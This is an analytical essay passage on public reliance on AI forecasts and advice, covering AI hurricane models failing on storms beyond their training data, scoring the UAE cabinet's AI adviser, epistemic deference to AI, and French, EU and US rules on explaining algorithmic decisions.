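Most of the arguments against convicting Ryan do not apply to a hurricane warning. Officials who issue a warning accuse nobody, so Buchak's argument about blame is irrelevant. Wasserman's complaint about ignoring a person's capacity to choose differently is also irrelevant, because the warning predicts what a storm will do. An official who announces a 10 percent chance of flooding does not claim to know that the flood will come. Because the warning covers everyone in the area, it is closer to a general policy decision than to a decision about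 an individual.

However, none of these features is enough by itself. Loomis's risk score also concerned the future. A letter can tell a claimant that she no longer qualifies for benefits without accusing her of anything. And if an agency stopped payments to a whole neighborhood because 95 percent of the claimants there were ineligible, the decision would apply to everyone in the area but still wrong the 5 percent who were eligible.

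It seems more important that an evacuation mainly benefits the people it burdens. In the example, evacuating costs each resident $1,000 on average and provides protection worth $2,000 by the officials' own figures. A longer prison sentence for Loomis would burden him mostly to protect other people. Jorgensen's condition for criminal law is that burdens people cannot avoid must bring greater benefits to those same people. If we extended this condition to emergencies, it would allow the evacuation.

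People can also check forecasts quickly. The NHC issued 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025, each looking up to five days ahead. Because a warning does not change where the storm goes, forecasters can score their predictions whatever officials decide, whereas in Dane County the judge's decisions hid some of the outcomes. Few government policies can be judged as clearly as a forecast within a week. But it is harder to check whether an evacuation was worthwhile, because nobody can observe how many people would have died without it.

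Finally, the forecast is much better evidence about this storm than a market share is about one bus accident. The NHC's baseline for tracks is closer to a bare statistic, because it uses the history of past storms and a few facts about this one, such as its current motion, but nothing about the surrounding atmosphere. Its average error at three days was more than four times DeepMind's. DeepMind's model starts from current conditions, so if the winds steering the storm had been different, its forecast would probably have been different too. The forecast therefore has counterfactual sensitivity even though it comes with no reasons, and it is a counterexample to the second premise of the argument against the benefits officer.

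People also accept warnings based on something closer to a bare statistic. The NHC's public maps show a cone around the probable path of a storm's center. To draw it, forecasters place circles along the predicted track, each large enough to contain two-thirds of the official forecast errors from the past five years. In the Atlantic in 2026, the circle for two days ahead has a radius of 62 nautical miles for every storm, although the NHC's forecasts tend to be more accurate for strong storms than for weak ones. The cone may be too wide for some storms and too narrow for others, which is a reason to improve it but hardly wrongs anyone living inside it.

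### When the order reaches one resident

An evacuation order burdens people more than a forecast does. In some US states, refusing to leave is an offense. Some residents will lose wages or have nowhere to go, and moving can be dangerous for seriously ill people.

Suppose that moving a frail patient has a 1 percent chance of killing her. If she stays, there is a 10 percent chance of a storm surge, and a surge would have a 5 percent chance of killing her. Her risk from staying is therefore 0.5 percent, so the evacuation order that protects her neighbors doubles her risk of death. She can accept the forecast completely and still have a good objection to the order.

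She needs a way to tell an official about her health, and an explanation of the forecast would not help her much. If the police remove or fine her, they are making a decision about a named person, so facts about her should count. There may be no time for a hearing in the hours before a storm, but officials can arrange exemptions before the season starts and hear her objections before they collect a fine.

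### Storms stronger than any in the data

Officials may also have to rely on a model in conditions that its track record does not cover. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested such a case in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* by training FourCastNet without the strongest storms. "Gray swans" are events that are physically possible but absent from the historical record.

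The researchers trained one version of the model on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015, after removing every sample in which air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so this removed nearly all cyclones in Categories 3 to 5, the top three of the five hurricane categories. It also cut the data by a quarter. To check whether any errors came from having less data, they trained another version with a random quarter of the data removed but the strong storms kept. They trained five copies of each version and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

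The version trained without strong cyclones did about as well as the others on everyday weather, on weaker cyclones and even on the tracks of the Category 5 storms. But it badly underestimated how strong those storms would become. In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 miles per hour in a day. Every forecast from this version showed Lee weakening at first, and the predicted pressure stayed above 980 hectopascals for all five days, while the study's threshold for Category 5 was 970. Both versions trained with strong storms predicted the rapid strengthening fairly well, though about a day late. Sun and colleagues point out that nothing in the failed forecasts indicated that they were wrong.

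An official who looked only at scores for ordinary weather could not have told these versions apart. Likewise, the benefits officer's system could fail for claimants whose circumstances are rare in its training data.

The researchers also removed strong storms from the training data for only one ocean basin at a time, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. FourCastNet could still predict some of the strong storms in that basin, apparently because it had learned from similar ones elsewhere. Storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure did not help, probably because different physical processes drive them. The model's success seems to depend on whether the training data contain a physically similar storm from anywhere in the world.

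Current models have some Category 5 hurricanes in their training data, so the experiment does not show that they miss such storms. The 2025 Atlantic season had three, and DeepMind's wind forecasts were still about as good as the official ones. The danger is a storm stronger than any in the data. The experiment also used an older model, FourCastNet, partly because retraining it takes little computing power, but Sun and colleagues expect similar results from newer models that learn in the same way.

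Researchers disagree about how far the problem extends to other weather. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, found that ECMWF's physics-based model beat several learned models on record heat, cold and wind over land. Their main comparison used only cases in which a record had occurred, which can favor a model that predicts too many records. A model that always predicted a record would never miss one, just as the rule "always blame Blue" never misses an accident that Blue caused. Zhang and colleagues recognized this bias, and the physics-based model also did better in their additional tests.

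But those learned models each produced a single forecast, which tends toward the average of the possible outcomes and so smooths out extremes. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested AI ensembles and counted false alarms as well as missed records. The AI ensembles beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat and cold records at almost every range, even when the new record exceeded the old one by a wide margin. Their advantage on wind shrank as the records became more extreme. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) also found that AI ensembles did better on record heat, and measurements from weather stations confirmed this.

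AI models therefore do not always fail when the weather breaks a record. But these studies used local records. A temperature that has never occurred in one city may be common in another, and the results from separate ocean basins suggest that learned models can sometimes forecast events that are new to one region but appear in training data from another. A cyclone stronger than any in the training data is a harder test, and good results on local heat records do not show that a model would forecast such a storm well.

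### What forecasters do about the gap

Forecasters protect themselves mainly by continuing to use physics-based models. ECMWF upgraded both AIFS and its physics-based system on the same day in May 2026. Hogsett says the two kinds of model make different kinds of errors, so comparing them gives forecasters a better idea of what might happen. In 2025, AI models identified the likely track and intensity of Hurricane Melissa very early, but Hogsett warns against judging a model by one storm and says traditional models did better in other cases.

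The NHC's forecasters also have information beyond any one model's output, including measurements from aircraft that fly into storms. For storms that strengthened rapidly from 2023 to 2025, official forecasts predicted more of the rapid strengthening than the models forecasters could consult at the time. This does not show that people will outperform the newest AI models, which were unavailable for most of that period.

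Another approach is to create the missing storms. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. The simulated storm took a path like that of Hurricane Sandy, which turned west and struck the US East Coast in 2012, but its central pressure was more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. Emergency planners could prepare for such storms, and developers could train models on them. The simulated storms have to be realistic, though, or a model will learn false patterns. Sun and colleagues think physics-based simulations are more promising for this purpose than storms produced by generative AI.

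Until such methods are proven, officials may have to make decisions even when the two kinds of model disagree. Suppose, in the evacuation example, the learned models give a 2 percent chance of the surge and the physics-based models give 12 percent. If officials weight both equally, the probability is 7 percent, above the 5 percent threshold, so they should evacuate. To justify not evacuating, they would have to give the learned models more than 70 percent of the weight. A good record on ordinary storms would be a poor reason to weight them so heavily if the approaching storm were stronger than any in the training data.

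## The UAE cabinet's AI adviser: what a track record in policy would have to show

The cabinet of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) has decided to take advice from an AI system. A hurricane forecaster learns within days whether a forecast was right, but ministers who take an AI system's advice on taxes or schools may wait years to find out, and even then they may not be able to tell.

### Thirty-two advisers

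In June 2025 the UAE's prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle with focus on foreign trade*, the system would also advise the boards of all federal bodies and government companies and analyze their decisions in real time.

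On September 2, 2026, the cabinet approved a more specific system, the Cabinet AI Advisor, made up of 32 specialized AI advisers. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, they assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each subject before the cabinet, relate it to practice abroad and to national priorities, and make recommendations. They also follow up with ministers on how decisions are carried out. The technology site tbreak, citing other news reports, adds that the system links new subjects to past cabinet decisions and gives a final recommendation on each one. The September announcement does not mention the National Artificial Intelligence System, so it is unclear whether the 32 advisers belong to it or have replaced it.

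Ministers still make the decisions, at least formally. Al Amir (2026), in *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities*, describes a decree-law from December that lets AI systems analyze and recommend but forbids them to exercise discretionary powers. The amount of human oversight must match the risks. If AI plays a substantive role in preparing a decision with legal consequences, the people affected must be told. The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (2026) also reports that AI recommendations need human review. Neither account mentions whether the law covers the cabinet's own advisers, and the cabinet itself will write the detailed regulations. In September it also approved an AI-supported system for issuing its decisions quickly, which may make it harder to distinguish advice from decisions.

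Sheikh Mohammed said the aim was "faster and more accurate decisions". But the announcement gives no figure for the advisers' accuracy, no method of measuring it and no plan to publish their reasoning. It promises to keep cabinet business confidential. The recommendations draw on "an approved set of inputs and sources", but the announcement does not name the sources or the people who approve them.

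Most cabinets also keep their officials' advice confidential, and few officials have a scored record. But a minister can question an official. *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence*, a paper on the British civil service by the Institute for Government, a think tank, notes that ministers typically ask officials how they reached a conclusion, partly to bring out the trade-offs. In the UK, guidance in the Analysis Function's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Hub* makes government analysts responsible for validating AI output, assessing risks such as bias, and making the professional judgment that shapes advice to ministers, and they remain accountable for the result.

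Analysts may not do all this, even when guidance tells them to. James Ancell, who leads a foresight team in Britain's Cabinet Office, admits in the Analysis Function's *How AI will reshape government analysis* that he can now build tools quickly without always fully understanding their code. He also imagines a "self-service" future in which ministers question AI systems directly and analysts mostly maintain the tools. The UAE's plan for AI advisers that work with ministers 24 hours a day sounds closer to that future.

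### Forecasts and recommendations

We can use sales figures to check a forecast that a tax will cut sales by 5 percent, but a recommendation to adopt the tax also depends on how much the government cares about each of the tax's effects.

Suppose a tax on sugary drinks would prevent 200 cases of diabetes a year and cost low-income households $10 million a year, or $50,000 for each case prevented. Even if an AI adviser forecasts both effects perfectly, two ministers who accept the forecast can disagree about the tax. One who would accept a cost to these households of up to $80,000 per case should adopt it, and one who would accept only $30,000 should reject it. If the adviser recommends the tax, its recommendation implies that preventing a case is worth more than $50,000 of this cost, whether or not the advice includes that number. In the evacuation example, by contrast, officials themselves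 decided that a life was worth $10 million, and the weather model supplied only a probability.

Giving the adviser a list of national priorities does not solve the problem, because priorities conflict. In September the UAE's cabinet also approved an ecotourism policy meant to balance economic development with protecting ecosystems. The number of visitors a nature reserve should admit depends on how the government ranks those two aims. The Institute for Government warns that an official who starts from an AI draft may not notice that the draft puts some political principles above others, and so may give advice contrary to the minister's views.

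A claim that an adviser's recommendations are right 90 percent of the time is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as right. If evaluators count a recommendation as right when ministers accept it, the record measures only how often ministers agree with the adviser. To judge recommendations by how well the policies turn out, someone must first decide which outcomes are good, and the same recommendations could score 90 percent by one government's priorities and 60 percent by its successor's.

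### How good AI is at forecasting

For forecasts alone, the evidence is much better. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of the ten best AI bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. The professionals won the summer 2026 round by an average of 0.26 points per question (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94 percent of the time. A year earlier, the professionals had won by 20.03 points.

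Such a result does not prove that the teams are equally good. When Wilson ranked the participants individually, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in spring.

The questions were about events whose outcomes would soon be known. For the summer season, which began on May 18, Metaculus planned 300 to 500 questions, some written for the tournament and some from its main site. Participants gave probabilities for yes-or-no, multiple-choice and numerical questions. According to Metaculus, typical spring questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public before March 15. Topics included elections, geopolitics, health and space. The two teams competed on 99 of the spring questions, all of which resolved within months.

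Another benchmark supports the same conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI systems with people who have exceptional forecasting records. However, the institute last collected these people's forecasts in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would do on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that forecasters can answer many of the benchmark's questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, from existing databases. It argues that decision-makers bring forecasters novel situations with little data. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection seems right about cabinets, because ministers rarely need to know only whether something will happen by a given date.

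Ministers more often need a conditional forecast, such as what would happen to crime if the government cut police budgets. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI still trailed the best human forecasters on such questions. The systems tested are now old, and the institute is preparing a new test.

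### Why policy advice is harder to score

Hurricane forecasters can check hundreds of forecasts a year, all about the same kind of event. A cabinet makes fewer major decisions, on more varied subjects. At its September meeting, the UAE cabinet dealt with driverless cars, ecotourism, financial standards and a school curriculum on AI. Good advice about driverless cars would be weak evidence that the same system gives good advice about schools.

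Results also come slowly. A child who starts school in 2026 will probably not look for a job until the late 2030s. By then, developers will have replaced today's models many times, so the completed record would describe a system no longer in use. The government can look for earlier signs, and it said that a pilot of the curriculum had already shown positive results in public schools. But a pilot can more easily show that pupils learned the material than that it helped them later.

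Also, nobody sees what would have happened under the option the cabinet rejected. Random assignment can help, as it did in Dane County, and a government can sometimes introduce a policy in randomly chosen districts first. It cannot do this with a treaty or an exchange rate.

Without such an experiment, even accurate forecasts can lead ministers to choose the wrong policy. Suppose that a stimulus package always lowers unemployment by one percentage point:

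| | Unemployment with stimulus | Unemployment without stimulus |
|---|---|---|
| Recession year | 8% | 9% |
| Normal year | 4% | 5% |

The two kinds of year are equally common, but governments adopt a stimulus in nine out of ten recession years and only one out of ten normal years. Average unemployment is then

0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 4 = 7.6 percent

in years with a stimulus and

0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.4 percent

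in years without one. An adviser that forecast 7.6 percent if the government adopted a stimulus and 5.4 percent if it did not would be right on average. But a cabinet that took the difference as the effect of the policy would reject a measure that always helps.

The adviser could avoid this by making separate forecasts for recessions and normal years. Alexander explains that a causal forecast is basically a combination of many conditional forecasts like these. Ten yes-or-no variables produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for people to forecast separately, though an AI system might do it with little computation. At least one company tries something similar, but no study has shown how well it works. The approach helps only if the combinations include the variables that matter.

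The Forecasting Research Institute is testing causal forecasts directly in Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilizations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens in both versions. Real countries are harder to forecast, but the experiment may at least show how much less accurate AI systems are on causal questions than on ordinary ones.

Finally, a track record may become a less reliable guide as conditions change. Alexander notes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they put the chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' famous Millennium Prize problems that year at only 5 percent, but AI did solve one. An adviser with an excellent record on pensions might therefore do badly on AI policy, just as a weather model can fail on a storm stronger than any in its training data.

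Policies can also change the behavior that a forecast relies on, because hospital staff, unlike storms, respond to targets. The Institute for Government points out that making hospitals more efficient requires knowing which parts of the system people are gaming and how doctors, nurses and administrators would react to a change. Insiders may know this even if no one has written it down.

### How much can a short record prove?

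Suppose a government manages to score 20 of its adviser's recommendations, and 16 of them, or 80 percent, turn out to be right. The 95 percent confidence interval for the adviser's true rate, meaning the share it would get right over a very large number of similar cases, runs from about 56 to 94 percent. An adviser with a true rate of 56 percent, not much better than a coin toss, would get 16 or more right in about one in 40 such trials, and one with a true rate of 94 percent would get 16 or fewer right about as often.

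A perfect record also proves less than it seems to. If an adviser's true error rate is e, its chance of making no errors in 100 cases is (1 − e)¹⁰⁰. We can find the highest error rate that would still produce a perfect record 5 percent of the time:

(1 − e)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so e ≈ 0.03.

A hundred recommendations without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to about 3 percent. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of error-free cases, so the government would need about 300 such cases to bring the limit down to 1 percent. If it scored 50 recommendations a year, this would take six years.

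The count also treats all errors as equal, but ninety-nine sensible changes to parking rules would not make up for one recommendation that caused a banking crisis.

Both calculations assume that the cases are independent and that future cases will resemble past ones. If all 20 recommendations depended on oil prices staying high, a single fall in the price could make most of them wrong. The 20 outcomes would then be closer to one test than to 20.

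A government that has many advisers and relies mainly on the one with the best record also risks rewarding luck. Suppose each of 32 advisers makes 20 recommendations, each with a 70 percent chance of being right. Any given adviser has about a 3.5 percent chance of getting 18 or more right, but if their results are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 69 percent. For the same reason, Metaculus considers its comparison of teams more rigorous than its individual ranking.

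A government could learn faster by scoring forecasts as well as recommendations. The adviser on the drinks tax could predict sales after six months, revenue after a year and household spending after two. If each of 20 recommendations came with ten dated forecasts, officials would have 200 results to check, though forecasts about the same policy would not be fully independent. Officials would have to record the forecasts before the decision, and they would still learn little about effects that take decades.

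### Would the advice have changed if the policy had been harmful?

An adviser that approves everything can also have a good record. Ministries usually examine proposals before they reach the cabinet, so most may be sound. If 16 of 20 proposals are beneficial and four are harmful, a program that always recommends adoption is right 80 percent of the time. Like the rule "always blame Blue", it has no counterfactual sensitivity, because it would have recommended the beneficial policies even if they had been harmful.

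The four harmful proposals are therefore the most informative. Even if the adviser opposed three of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of harmful proposals it would oppose runs from about 19 to 99 percent. If the cabinet had followed the adviser and rejected those three, nobody could be sure that they would have done harm.

Officials can test an AI adviser more directly by changing the evidence it is given. For the drinks tax, they could remove a study showing that people drink less sugar and add an equally realistic one showing that they switch to other sweet foods. If the system still recommended the tax with equal confidence, its advice would probably not depend on whether the tax worked. Officials could run hundreds of these tests without waiting for any policy to take effect, which would be impractical with a human adviser.

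These tests show only whether the advice responds to the documents. If a policy is harmful for a reason that no document mentions, the adviser may recommend it anyway. The UAE's choice of approved inputs and sources therefore matters. Restricting the sources can keep out unreliable material, but if officials approved only sources that favored a policy, even an excellent system might not detect the harm.

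Using past cabinet decisions carries a similar risk. They can help an adviser avoid contradicting existing policy, but the adviser might also learn to predict what ministers will approve instead of what will work. If the government scored recommendations by how often ministers accepted them, this flaw would improve the adviser's record.

Evaluators could also test the system on old policies whose results are now known, but it may have learned those results in training. They would therefore have to choose policies whose results became clear only after its training data ended, and these are recent policies for which little evidence exists.

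If an adviser passed such tests, its recommendations would depend on facts about the particular policy, so they would not be bare statistical evidence, even if ministers saw no reasons for them. Ministers also blame nobody when they adopt a drinks tax. The main objection to relying on a cabinet adviser is therefore that, without a suitable record or tests of this kind, ministers have little reason to think its advice is usually right. This objection is more basic than the objections to convicting Ryan, the prisoner in the yard.

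### Should ministers set aside their own reasons?

Suppose a government had solved these problems and knew its adviser was more reliable than its ministers. Philosophers disagree about what the ministers should then do with their own opinions.

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski has argued that a human authority's judgment should replace your own reasons. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) calls the machine version of this view AI Preemptionism. The main argument for it is that if a system has a better track record than you, you will do best by adopting its answer, and mixing in your own judgment risks making you less accurate. The benefits officer who rejected ten recommendations without knowing which were wrong had this problem.

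Lange rejects AI Preemptionism for three main reasons. An expert may have overlooked something you know, and the success of an AI system can tempt people to assume that it has considered everything. People who always defer may stop being able to notice when a source has become unreliable, especially if AI also shapes the other information they see. And if the system gives no reasons, someone who discards their own is left without any. A doctor who adopts an unexplained diagnosis this way no longer understands why she believes it.

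He proposes instead that a user should weigh the system's output together with her own reasons. A simple example shows what difference this can make. Suppose that half of all proposals are good, that an adviser judges 90 percent of them correctly, and that a minister working alone judges 70 percent correctly. Each is equally reliable on good and bad proposals, and their errors are independent. If the minister overrules the adviser whenever they disagree, she will be right 70 percent of the time instead of 90. But her opinion still contains information. If the adviser favors a proposal and she opposes it, the probability that it is good is

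(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) ≈ 0.79.

If they both favor it, the probability is about 95 percent. A preemptionist would tell her to be 90 percent confident in both cases. If she had to choose the likelier answer, she should side with the adviser either way. But if she wanted to be at least 85 percent sure because the policy would be hard to reverse, her own doubts would be a good reason not to adopt it.

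A preemptionist could reply that people often misjudge their own reliability. If the minister wrongly thought she was right 95 percent of the time, she would overrule the adviser whenever they disagreed and do worse than if she had ignored her own opinion. Her agreement would also add little evidence if she had formed her view from the same briefings as the system. Which approach works better may depend on how accurately ministers judge their own reliability.

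Lange turns his view into a rule with four exceptions. A user should withhold or reconsider deference if:

- the question lies outside the domain in which the system has been validated;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise, she should defer. This rule is closer to preemptionism than it first appears. In the numerical example, the minister has doubts but may have no new evidence, and she is less reliable than the adviser. Under the rule, she should defer if no other exception applies, although weighing all the evidence would lower her confidence to 79 percent. Lange's general principle and his practical rule can therefore lead to different decisions in close cases.

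The exception for new evidence is probably the most useful to a minister. Suppose the system recommends a target for hospital waiting times, but she has heard privately that managers plan to meet it by removing patients from the list. Lange suggests she can give the system this information and ask again, or weigh it against the recommendation herself. Asking again would also make it harder to use "I know something the system doesn't" as an excuse for ignoring unwelcome advice.

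Ministers need expert officials to notice such things. Lange thinks his approach will help people keep their skills, because they must keep looking for reasons not to defer. The Institute for Government is more worried, because junior officials have traditionally learned their subject by gathering and summarizing evidence, which is the work AI does fastest. The institute suggests reserving some of this work for them, or having senior officials train them more like apprentices.

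Lange expects few current systems to earn the deference he describes. They would need sustained accuracy in their domain, continuing checks on their reliability, and ways for users to detect problems. He thinks some narrow tools for reading medical images come close. The hurricane models probably do too. The UAE's government has not published evidence that its cabinet advisers come close, and they cover a much wider range of subjects.

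Even an adviser that met all these conditions would have earned deference only about facts, because both views in this dispute concern what to believe. The minister considering the drinks tax could accept that it would prevent 200 cases of diabetes and cost poor households $10 million, and still reject the tax because she thought that burden was too high. The adviser's record of accurate forecasts would give her no reason to change that judgment.

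## French and EU law: must the state be able to explain an accurate algorithm?

Lange's exceptions help a minister decide when to trust a system that gives no reasons. French and EU law deal with the relationship between a public authority and the person it makes a decision about. In June 2018, France's Constitutional Council upheld part of a law that let authorities base individual decisions entirely on an algorithm (decision 2018-765 DC). It did so only because the authority must be able to explain to the person how it used the algorithm in their case, and the Council made no exception for algorithms that are usually right.

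### Algorithms that rewrite their own rules

The senators who challenged the law argued that an authority that automatically follows an algorithm gives up its power to assess each person's situation. They also feared that a "self-learning" algorithm could change the rules it applies, so that not even the authority would know which rules had produced a decision.

The Council answered the first complaint by reading the law narrowly. An authority may apply only rules and criteria that it has defined in advance, and they must comply with existing law. The Council also relied on several safeguards:

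- The authority must tell the person that it used an algorithm and, on request, describe the algorithm's main features. If it cannot do so without revealing a protected secret, it may not base the decision on the algorithm alone.
- The person can appeal to the authority, which must then reconsider without relying only on the algorithm. A court can also demand details of how the algorithm works.
- The algorithm may not use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, political opinions or health.

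The Council largely accepted the second complaint. An authority must control the algorithm and any changes to it well enough to explain to the person, "in detail and in an intelligible form", how the algorithm handled their case. An individual decision therefore may not be based solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

This requirement is narrower than a ban on machine learning. Developers usually finish training a model before anyone uses it, and an authority could test and approve each new version. A commercial chatbot would probably fail the requirement if its vendor updated it without telling the authority. But a model that no longer changes can still fail the duty to explain. If it combines thousands of features in ways that its developers cannot follow, the authority may know how often it is right and still be unable to explain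 in detail how it processed one claimant's case.

French rules also apply when an official makes the final decision. A 2017 decree lists what a person can ask for: how far the algorithm contributed to the decision, the data it used and their sources, the factors and weights as applied to that person, and the operations it performed. A French government guide, data.gouv.fr's *Fiche pratique : l'obligation de mention explicite*, counts even an Excel workbook or a paper grid for scoring projects as an algorithm. Since July 2020, a fully automated decision has been void if the authority does not disclose that it used an algorithm. In France, the benefits officer would have to disclose her system even if she reviewed each recommendation.

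### When a score counts as the decision

EU law begins with a narrower rule. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, for explicit consent and for decisions that a national law authorizes with suitable safeguards. The French law was one such national law.

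A 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice limits how far companies and agencies can avoid Article 22 by having a person sign off on what the software produces. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. A lender had turned down an applicant after a negative assessment from SCHUFA, which refused to reveal how it weighed the data and argued that only the lender had made a decision. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that the Court held the score itself to be an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make a contract. Otherwise the applicant might get no explanation, because the lender would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would have no duty to tell.

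The ruling concerned two companies, but its reasoning would also fit a benefits agency that buys risk scores from a contractor. The Court did not set a percentage for "strongly". European data protection authorities had already advised in 2018 that human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data.

A claimant needs to know whether the officer had any basis for her decision other than the system's recommendation. How often the officer agrees with the system is a poor test of this. An officer who opens every file and finds the system right 95 percent of the time will agree with it 95 percent of the time, but so might an officer who opens no files and rejects 5 percent of recommendations at random.

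### What the person must be told

In the Austrian case *Dun & Bradstreet*, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated assessment that her credit was insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, later told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score indicating that she was very creditworthy, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

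According to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company had to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer could understand which of her data it had used and how. The word "actually" excludes a plausible reason written afterward, such as ChatGPT's sentences about the humanities grants.

The Court also ruled that handing over an algorithm, or a detailed account of every step, is not enough, because most people could not understand either. But a complicated system does not excuse a company from explaining. The Court suggested telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result.

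That kind of explanation can be both true and misleading. Suppose a benefits system flags anyone who scores at least 60 points. It gives one claimant 40 points for wages that an employer reported, 15 for a recent change of address and 10 for being under 30. Her total is 65, and removing any one of these factors would bring it below 60. The agency could truthfully write that the system would not have flagged her without the reported wages, and leave out her age. The Court's requirement that she can understand *which* data the system used should prevent this.

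Dun & Bradstreet had refused to disclose more, citing trade secrets. The Court held that a company making this argument must show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the person may see. A country may not adopt a general rule exempting trade secrets from disclosure. French law is stricter with public authorities in one respect. An authority that cannot disclose how an algorithm works may not rely on it alone.

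### What applies in December 2026

The EU's 2024 AI Act was meant to fill the gap that Article 22 of the GDPR leaves when a person makes the decision with an AI system's help. Under Article 14 of the Act, providers must design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, and override or stop it. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

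The list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke benefits. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organizations that use such systems, notes that the organization making the decision must explain it, not the system's developer. A claimant could therefore ask the benefits agency directly.

She probably cannot do so yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, postponed the rules for the listed high-risk uses, including Article 14, from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, on the stated ground that technical standards and national regulators were not ready. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* does not postpone it by name. But Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among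 those postponed.

Another amendment extends the wait for high-risk systems already in use before December 2027. The Act will apply to the organizations using them only if the systems' design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. Read literally, the amendment covers every benefits system in use today, so some claimants may have no right under Article 86 until 2030.

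The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR as part of a wider simplification of digital law. EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise among the member states appeared to drop this change. The member states announced their negotiating position in October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reported that talks with the other EU institutions were still to come. Until those talks produce a new law, the original Article 22 and the Court's rulings on it apply.

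### American guidance and the reach of the rules

In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget gave US federal agencies different instructions. Its memorandum M-25-21 covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices, including testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, trained human oversight, and, where appropriate, a way for affected people to get human review and appeal.

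The list includes no right to an explanation. An earlier memorandum, from March 2024, had required agencies to notify people when AI led to a decision against them and encouraged agencies to explain such decisions. But in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that officials must give welfare recipients advance notice of the reasons and a hearing before ending their payments. The person who decides must also state the reasons and the evidence. An American benefits officer who cited only her system's accuracy would have trouble meeting that standard.

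| Rule | Does it apply if an official makes the final decision? | What the affected person can get | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| French rules on public algorithms | Yes; stricter if the algorithm decides alone | Notice and, on request, the data, factors and weights in their case | In force |
| GDPR Article 22 and the related right to information | Only if the automated result in effect settles the matter | How the system used their data; usually human review | In force; amendments under negotiation |
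| AI Act Article 86 | Yes | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Probably not yet usable |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Yes, if AI is a principal basis | Human review and an appeal where appropriate | Agencies' deadline passed in April 2026 |

The European rights in the table concern decisions about individuals, so none of them would entitle a citizen to an explanation of an AI adviser's recommendation to tax sugary drinks. American law draws roughly the same line, requiring a hearing for the paving charge in Londoner but not for the general rise in Denver's property valuations. The US memorandum reaches a little further because it includes effects on public safety. It might cover an AI forecast behind a federal storm warning, but it would require testing and monitoring rather than an explanation of the forecast.

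### Lazar's argument from publicity

Requiring the state to explain its algorithms can make its decisions less accurate. Suppose an agency can choose between an explainable system that is right in 92 percent of cases and an opaque one that is right in 95 percent. Over 10,000 decisions, the explainable system makes 800 mistakes and the opaque one makes 500. Anyone who defends a duty to explain should be able to say what justifies the 300 additional mistakes.

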